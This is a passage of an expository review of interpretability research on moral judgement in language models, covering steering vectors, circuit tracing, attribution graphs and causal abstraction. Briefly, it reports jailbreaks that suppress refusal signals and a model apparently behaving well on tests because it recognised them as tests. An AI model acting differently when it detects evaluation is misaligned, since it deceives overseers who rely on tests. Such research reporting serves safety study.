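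We therefore can't use the number of successes to tell moral vectors from irrelevant ones. We might be able to use the size of the slopes, but Yu and colleagues report no steering with random directions for comparison. A fair comparison would run the same search over layers for each random direction. Yu and colleagues could also choose the layer using half of the questionnaire and measure the effect on the other half.

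### Priming and other questionnaires

On the questionnaire, adding a vector built from scenes of cruelty may be much like describing cruelty to the model just before asking how much compassion matters. The answer could shift because the topic is more prominent, even if the model uses nothing like a "care" variable when it judges a story. One could test this by putting the scenarios in the prompt and comparing the effect with that of steering. Each vector's success also depended only on the items for its own foundation, so a vector that made the model agree more with every statement would have passed for all five.

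Yu and colleagues answer this objection well by showing that steering also changes answers to questionnaires from outside Moral Foundations Theory. For this test they used a different vector, the average for care scenarios minus the average for authority scenarios. They chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, then kept it fixed while the model answered psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 21-item survey of personal values. Steering towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as tradition and conformity.

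The scores shifted in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (six scores for each of 14 models), or 76%. In eight models, all six scores moved as predicted. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted liberal direction.

This is better evidence than the 68 out of 70, because the researchers did not choose the layer for its effect on the second survey. They also adjusted each model's answers for its average rating, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. But the 84 cases overlap, since two of the six scores are broader groupings that include the other four. Some of the effects with the correct sign are negligible, and the base version of Mistral 7B got every sign wrong. Priming also remains possible, because a survey item about helping others is close in meaning to the care scenarios, even though it comes from a different theory.

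Yu and colleagues' measurements fit the standard theory poorly, although the team sees the results as support for moral pluralism. Loyalty and authority were barely separable in any of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. Like Reblitz-Richardson's study, theirs did not recover the individualizing and binding groups.

The steering results support the narrower claim that directions built from moral scenarios can shift what a model says about its values. Whether they affect its verdicts is untested. One could steer along the care-minus-authority direction while the model judges the nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, then, without steering, remove the direction and see whether the verdict changes. If the model normally weighs care against authority along that direction, both interventions should affect the verdict.

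### Harmfulness and refusal

Even when steering changes a model's verdict, it may be acting on the response that usually accompanies the judgement rather than on the judgement itself. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models, which learn to refuse harmful requests, represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Earlier work had identified a direction that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it represented harmfulness.

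Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. They looked at cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

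The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions. Their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a test that distinguishes them. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

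The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence, because a vector that only produced refusals would not make the model answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take it to mean that the model still judged the request harmless, but they also say that this direction promotes refusal words, including "No". Steering along it could therefore have kept the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement was. Asking whether the request is safe would help, because the normal answer would then be "Certainly" and a push towards "No" would be visible.

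Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost intact. In the chat model Qwen2, a detector they built from this signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) presents a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse what it represents as harmful.

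The same check applies to moral verdicts. A steering vector that makes a model answer "No" to "Was the father's break-in justified?" should also make it answer "Yes" to "Was the break-in wrong?"

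## Tracing circuits from input to output

A steering experiment can show that a direction affects a verdict, but it doesn't show how the words of a story normally produce activity along that direction, or what later layers do with it. To trace the whole route, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a small part of this graph. The paper tests a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the remainder behaves like the whole model.

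### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied the name-copying task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. A model could choose the right name by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

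The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from the head to the final scores. Ordinary activation patching changes the head's output for every later component. The researchers took the replacement values from copies of the sentences with three unrelated names. Because no name repeats in these copies, none is the right answer.

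Three late heads did the most to favour the right name. On average they gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59, and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. They then searched for the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and for the heads that feed into those. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

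| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first one |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the copied information |
| Subject-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
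| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over some of the copying if researchers ablate the name movers |

The subject-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and its position in the sentence, but the position matters more. The position seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers patched these heads with outputs from sentences where the position differed, the gap fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The procedure of discarding repeated names fits the model's answers, but nobody could have learned from it that the model uses pointers to positions.

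If the model finds the right name by detecting which one repeats, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length doesn't explain the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

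### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three standards. Let $F(M)$ be the average gap for the whole model and $F(C)$ the average gap for the circuit alone. The notation $\setminus K$ means that we also ablate a set of components $K$.

- A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is complete if the two still match after the same damage, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ taken from the circuit.
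- It is minimal if every component matters. For each component $v$ there must be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose a model has two identical routes, and each can produce a gap of 3 on its own. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, because the gap is 3 with or without the other. But if we ablate the shared route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's gap falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete. For minimality, we also ablate a set $K$ of other components, because in a circuit with both routes, ablating a head in one has no effect until the other is gone.

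The 26 heads produced a gap 0.46 smaller than the full model's, so they recovered 87% of the behaviour. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the gap. The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the model had similar gaps when the researchers ablated random heads or a whole group of heads. When a search algorithm chose which heads to ablate to increase the difference between the circuit and the model, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Components outside the circuit evidently contribute to the behaviour when those heads are ablated.

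Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse one. A version without the backup and negative heads had a gap within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but ablating random heads or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The 87% also covers less than the whole task. Wang and colleagues left every feed-forward block in place, and the model can't do the task if they ablate all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer. Their ablations also preserved what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit explains only which of two names scores higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the model's errors on the same task and reports the model's accuracy as only 79.7%, probably because the model sometimes predicts some other word and the score counts those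 predictions as errors.

Interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a causal test can mislead if nobody tries it on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analyses of the time found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the indirect object circuit, one alternative would be a different set of 26 heads from the same layers.

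### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components, and one head may do unrelated jobs on different text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) therefore builds circuits from features rather than heads, in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is built from features, but it predicts what a feed-forward block will add to the residual stream rather than reconstructing the activation it reads. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model made of features that people can label. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement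 model had the same most likely next token 50% of the time.

The replacement model isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real block's output. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee a match however bad the transcoder was.

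With those parts frozen, the graph for a prompt follows from simple arithmetic. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from these to a "say DAG" feature. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the three letters contribute 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 to that feature, a feature for acronyms contributes 0.6, and error terms contribute 0.5. The total is 4.0, and the letters account for 2.9 of it.

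A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the published diagrams group similar features.

The original model might reach the same output in a different way from the one the graph shows. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed the model's activations along a feature's direction and observed whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, with some deviations.

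### Error terms and frozen attention

Many graphs don't yield a usable explanation. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, estimates that about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. Published examples probably come mostly from these prompts, so they suggest a higher success rate than a researcher should expect on a new prompt.

Error terms, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to predict, are one obstacle to tracing circuits. They have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to one stops there. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint review of circuit research by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations. In many of the graphs the reviewers studied, there were too many error terms to trace the important circuits.

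Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence. It would miss how the model detects the repeated name, because the inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. In the pharmacy story, it would not explain why a head attended to "desperate" instead of "broke into". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns by interactions between features, and adds the results to the graph.

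A transcoder may also make a rule look like a lookup table. Its training preserves the information in the activations but not their geometric arrangement. The joint review describes this happening with addition, where a smooth arrangement of numbers broke up into separate features for particular combinations of inputs. So a researcher can't rely on how the graph looks to tell whether a model combines harm with consent or stores a verdict for each case.

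### From one prompt to a pattern

The reviewers call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts in general. A graph for the pharmacy story might show that "desperate" raises the score for Yes through a feature for hardship. It wouldn't show whether the same feature matters in a story about a lie, or whether harsh wording lowers the score by the same route. To explain the framing effect, we would need to graph both tellings of many stories, describe what those graphs share, and test the shared part on new stories.

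Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from 15 templates so that their results would not depend on a single prompt. However, averages can hide differences between prompts. If framing affects half the stories through one set of heads and the other half through another set, the circuit for the average will contain both sets and will not correctly describe any individual story.

Their measure of faithfulness has a similar weakness because it compares average gaps. If the model has gaps of 2 and 5 on two sentences and the circuit has gaps of 5 and 2, the circuit gets a perfect score even though it matches the model on neither sentence. Comparing the gaps sentence by sentence would reveal the mismatch.

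### Circuits for moral choices

Circuit research on moral judgement is much less developed. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra simplified the problem by training a tiny transformer, with two layers and 104,000 weights, on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model's input is counts of 23 character types, such as doctors and criminals, on each side of the dilemma, rather than text. It predicted people's choices with 77% accuracy on held-out scenarios. No model could reach 100%, because people disagree about the same dilemma.

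To look for a circuit, Goel and colleagues worked out from pairwise comparisons how much weight the model gives each type of character. They labelled every dilemma by which side had the higher total weight, then trained a mask to select neurons whose output separates the labels. In the second layer's feed-forward block, the mask kept 45 of 256 neurons, and a simple classifier predicted the label from the block's masked output with 95% accuracy.

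Ablating those 45 neurons lowered the model's agreement with the labels only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always guessing the more common label would score 77.7%, so the ablation removed only about 8% of the model's advantage over guessing. Ablating random sets of 45 neurons did almost nothing, which suggests that the model does use the selected ones a little. But most of the decision must either depend on something else or survive their loss through backup routes. Goel and colleagues don't report a faithfulness test, which would keep the 45 neurons and ablate the rest.

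They also report that the model's bias against criminals arises almost entirely in the first layer, and its preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. This finding rests on correlations between attention weights and choices, so confirming it still requires an intervention. Even a complete circuit for this model would leave out much of moral judgement, since the model never has to work out from a story who is harmed or whether that person agreed to it.

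Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, try to control which ethical framework a large language model reasons with. They trace pathways for utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties. They look for points inside the layers where these pathways come together and then separate. Blocking the unwanted branch at such a point leaves the earlier computation intact, and this was enough on its own to increase reasoning in the chosen framework.

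For finer control, Yuan and colleagues find two directions at each branch point that distinguish the frameworks, then make the smallest change to the activation that gives the balance a user requests. In the simplest case, the two directions are at right angles. If an activation then measures 3 along the utilitarian direction and 1 along the deontological one, the smallest change that brings both to 2 is to subtract one unit of the first direction and add one unit of the second. In experiments on real-life dilemmas, the method reliably produced the requested balance and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

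This shows that the branch points are useful places to intervene, but it is weaker evidence about how a model reasons without intervention. Blocking deontological language could make a model's output sound more utilitarian even if the verdict came from elsewhere in the model. The ten heads that carry moral framing in Gemma are also only part of the path from input to output, and the steps between the story's wording and those heads remain unknown.

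### How far reverse-engineering can go

Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat a full account of a network's mechanisms as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. The team thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. Dictionaries of features leave errors that show no sign of going away, and backup components make ablations hard to interpret. Current systems also reason at length, hold long conversations and use tools, which involves far more computation than a circuit for one token covers.

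The Anthropic researchers' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When they subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the researchers did not need to trace a circuit.

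In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says researchers should judge it by results on concrete tasks. In the comments, one reader objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team's standard still leaves room for circuit research, because a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour, such as one about the sentences that repeat both names, counts as a suitable task.

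Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Investigators also want to know what a model represented at the moment it did something harmful. A partial account may be enough to answer a question about one incident, so the change makes sense even if full accounts are possible.

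Other researchers are still reverse-engineering models. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time. Cammarata probably has the best argument for this work. He thinks most neurons are already readable. Circuits built from those neurons would need no transcoder and would therefore have no error terms. He says he mostly understands one improved image model, and that versions of it remain broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of weights.

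A related finding from Goodfire, summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), suggests that such circuits could be fairly small. Pruning 92% of the weakest neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Pruning could still have a large effect on an unusual moral story even if the average loss rises only slightly, so its effect needs checking for each behaviour. The same essay notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret.

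Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments at a much larger scale than people could. Testing such agents on famous circuits would be misleading, because an agent could appear to discover a circuit that it was only recalling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit when asked, including the numbers of particular heads. A new moral circuit would be a better test. Even if an agent labelled every neuron in it correctly, someone would still have to work out what the neurons compute together, because the same parts and connections can fit more than one description of the algorithm.

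## When a network implements an algorithm

To claim that a circuit computes a particular rule, a researcher has to say which part of the circuit corresponds to each variable in the rule. Changing that part should then have the same effect on the answer as changing the variable. The theory of causal abstraction makes this test precise.

### Causal models and causal abstraction

A causal model has variables, possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the values of others. The rule about harm and consent is a small causal model. Its inputs are harm and consent, and the mechanism for the verdict sets it to "wrong" if there is harm and no consent. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for each unit's activation and mechanisms set by the weights.

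To intervene on a causal model, we replace a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and let everything else run as usual. If we fix consent at "yes", the verdict is "permissible" for every story, whatever it says about consent.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

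$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the network (the low-level model) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm (the high-level model).
- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the values of all the variables after the model has run.
- $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
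- $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into values of the algorithm's variables, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The condition holds if both procedures give the same values for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. Both translations come from an alignment map, which assigns a group of units to each variable and specifies which activations count as which value. The map can leave some units out.

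If we intervene only by choosing inputs and compare only the outputs, the condition just requires the algorithm to fit the network's outputs. To test whether the network implements the algorithm, we have to intervene on the units between input and output.

### A network that compares two pairs

Suppose a task has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if the first two inputs match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise the answer is 0. So (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0) have the answer 1, and (0,0,0,1) has the answer 0. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations.

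An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

Geiger and colleagues present a small network with hand-picked weights that implements this algorithm. Its first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

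ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is the distance between the first two inputs, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ is the distance between the last two. A second hidden layer prepares the terms of the output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2)$$

In the alignment map, $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1 = h_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $h_3 = h_4$, and $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0. The map leaves out the second hidden layer. If both pairs are equal, $y$ is 0 and the answer is 1. If only one pair is equal, $y$ is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is 0. If both pairs are unequal, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is 1.

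The paper misprints the last two output weights as +0.99. The original example, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), has minus signs in its output formula, and the network gives wrong answers without them.

An interchange intervention is activation patching from a source input into a base input, with the expected result worked out beforehand from the algorithm. With base (0,0,0,0) and source (1,0,0,0), it goes as follows:

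1. On the base input, all four hidden units are 0, so $y$ is 0 and the answer is 1.
2. On the source input, $h_1$ is 1 and the other three are 0.
3. We run the base input again with $h_1$ and $h_2$ set to their source values, 1 and 0. Now $d_1$ is 1 and $d_2$ is 0, so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is 0.
4. In the algorithm, $B_1$ is 0 for the source. Putting that value into the base run, where $B_2$ is 1, makes the two unequal, so the answer is 0.

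The network and the algorithm agree. But the source's own answer is also 0, so we would see the same result if $h_1$ and $h_2$ held the final answer.

Changing the base to (0,0,1,0) rules this out. The base and the source now both have the answer 0, but the algorithm's answer after the swap is 1, because both pairs count as unequal. The network also outputs 1. With the misprinted weights, $y$ would be 1.98 and the answer would be 0.

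The algorithm describes the network only when the network's activations are within their normal range. Interchange interventions don't test values outside that range, because they copy only activations that some input produces. Suppose we run (0,0,1,0) with $h_1$ set to 1,000. The first pair still counts as unequal, so the algorithm's answer is 1. But $y$ is 999 − 0.99 × 1,001, or about 8, so the network's answer is 0.

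### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for a swap of $B_1$, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. With the misprinted weights it would agree on 192, or 75%, and fail whenever both pairs ended up unequal. The faulty network perfectly implements a different algorithm, in which $C$ is 1 only if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. So an algorithm can have the right intermediate variables and still score only 75% because it combines them wrongly.

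### Distributed alignment search

Training usually spreads information over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not find groups of units that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but could find the variables after rotating the activation space.

An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows why a rotation can be necessary. Two units hold two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, and the output is 1 if both values are 1. If the values stand for harm and lack of consent, an output of 1 means "wrong".

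| Story | Harm, lack of consent | Activations of the two units |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, without consent | 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 |
| Punch, with consent | 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 |
| Punch, without consent | 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 |

Suppose we want to copy the harm value from the story about the punch with consent into the story about the tap. If we copy only the first unit, the activations become (0.94, 0.94), which no story produces, and the output stays at 0. If we undo the tilt, copy the harm value and then restore the tilt, the activations become (1.28, 0.60) and the output becomes 1, as the rule predicts.

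Distributed alignment search learns which rotation to use. In practice it learns a matrix $R$ whose columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

When $R$ has a single column, this is the formula for patching along one direction. For each pair of inputs, the researcher works out the algorithm's answer after the swap, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and adjusts $R$ to make the network more likely to give that answer. The network's weights stay fixed. The relevant accuracy is measured on new pairs that were not used to adjust $R$.

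Makelov and colleagues showed that such training can find directions the model doesn't normally use, so researchers need to compare any high-scoring direction with random ones and retest it on different prompts.

### Price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this method to a large general-purpose language model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told Alpaca, an early chat model with 7 billion weights, to say yes only if a price fell between two amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

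| Intermediate variables | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the limits are $2 and $6. A price of $8 fails only the upper check and a price of $1 fails only the lower one, so the answer is No both times. If Alpaca stores the two checks separately, swapping the upper check's result from the $1 run into the $8 run should change the output to Yes.

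The evidence clearly favours algorithms that check the limits. The algorithm with one check is compatible with the one with two, because it makes the same claim about the lower limit and leaves open how the model handles the upper one. The scores are the best from many layers and token positions, so they are probably a little too high. But the directions also worked when the researchers changed the limits (0.95), put irrelevant text before the question (0.83), or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" (0.83).

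These transfer tests were essential. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a model with random weights and reached accuracies of up to 69%, close to the 66% they would get by always choosing the most common answer. They even found directions that made the random model favour "dog" and "give" over "yes" and "no". But the directions from the random model scored 0% on every transfer test.

According to Wu and colleagues, 100% accuracy would show that the algorithm correctly describes the model's causal structure, but perhaps not that it is the only correct description. This depends on which alignment maps we allow. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

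Geiger and colleagues cite later work in which such variables also helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly on unusual versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

### Belief tracking in Llama 3

An algorithm for the price task needs only one or two intermediate variables. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm with many more steps, mainly in the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to output what Carla believes the cup contains.

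Prakash and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works with positions. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. Given the question about Carla and the cup, the algorithm finds the label "second drink" and then retrieves the word "coffee". A model could also answer more directly, by attaching "coffee" to Carla and the cup as it reads.

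To test this, they used a source story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and had new drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. They copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. The result should depend on what the activation holds at that layer:

| What the activation holds | Answer after the swap |
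|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the answer | Coffee |
| The word for the drink | Tea |
| The label "first drink" | Beer |

When they swapped the activation after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. When they swapped it between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently became "beer". Neither story has "beer" as its answer without the swap, so the change to "beer" is strong evidence for the position label. They got similar results when they swapped only a small part of the activation, which they found by learning which components to include rather than by learning a rotation.

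Another experiment shows that swapping activations in only one place can fail to reveal a variable. The researchers added sentences about whether one character could see what the other did. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the activations for either those sentences or the question and answer had no effect, but swapping both sets together changed the answer. The researchers suggest that each place holds a copy of the same label, and that the model can retrieve the information only if the copies match.

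The stories follow a fixed template, and the main tests include only stories for which the model answered correctly. In the stories without observers, each character knows only what they did themselves, so the algorithm tracks who put what where. The visibility experiments test something closer to belief tracking, but the researchers are less sure what information the model retrieves in them.

### What an accuracy of 70% can mean

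In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm with 70% accuracy is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and it learned to do so perfectly. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with a different pair.

The researchers could find and swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, every algorithm with a partial sum was accurate for some swaps but not others.

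One algorithm scored 100% at every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the total, so it predicts that a swap will produce the source's answer. Any part of the activations that carries all the relevant information about the three numbers will pass this test, even if the model hasn't added any of them yet. A perfect score is therefore uninformative if the algorithm doesn't specify any steps between the inputs and the answer.

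Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the model is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. They therefore combine several algorithms into one causal model and assign each input to one of them. For example, the combined model might start by adding the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, and otherwise start with the last two. If an input fits none of the informative algorithms well enough, they assign it to the uninformative one. The share of inputs assigned to the informative algorithms measures the strength of the hypothesis.

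They also trained the model on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every algorithm covered all the inputs, so the scores at that level were no help in telling a good description from a poor one.

Some of this improvement was guaranteed. The method first finds the algorithm that covers the most inputs and then assigns the remaining inputs to other algorithms, so a combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member. It also groups the inputs based on which swaps succeeded. The combination would be more convincing if the inputs in each group shared a property that let a researcher predict which group a new input belongs to.

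Accuracy can also understate how often a model uses an algorithm. If a model uses the algorithm on 80% of inputs, and a swap works only when the model uses it on both the base and the source, then 64% of swaps (0.8 × 0.8) would succeed, plus any that match by chance.

### A test for harm and consent

The same method could test whether a language model judges acts by the rule that harm without consent is wrong. The causal model would have variables for harm, consent and the verdict. The researcher would write stories about many harmful and harmless acts, with two versions of each story, one with consent and one without. The language model's verdicts must fit the rule before it makes sense to look for these variables inside it.

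The next step is to find directions for consent and copy them between stories. The first two swaps in the table are the ones that distinguished the two-variable program from the lookup program. The last three columns give the verdict expected if the model follows the rule, if the copied state holds the finished verdict, and if the copied state has no effect.

| Story being judged | State copied from | Rule | Finished verdict | No effect |
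|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch, with consent | Tap, without consent | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Tap, with consent | Punch, without consent | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Punch, without consent | Tap, with consent | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |

The researcher should report the three rows separately, because an overall accuracy score would hide these differences. There are 16 ways to choose the two stories from the four types. If all are equally common, a swap that does nothing and a swap that copies the finished verdict each match the rule in 12 of them, so both would score 75%.

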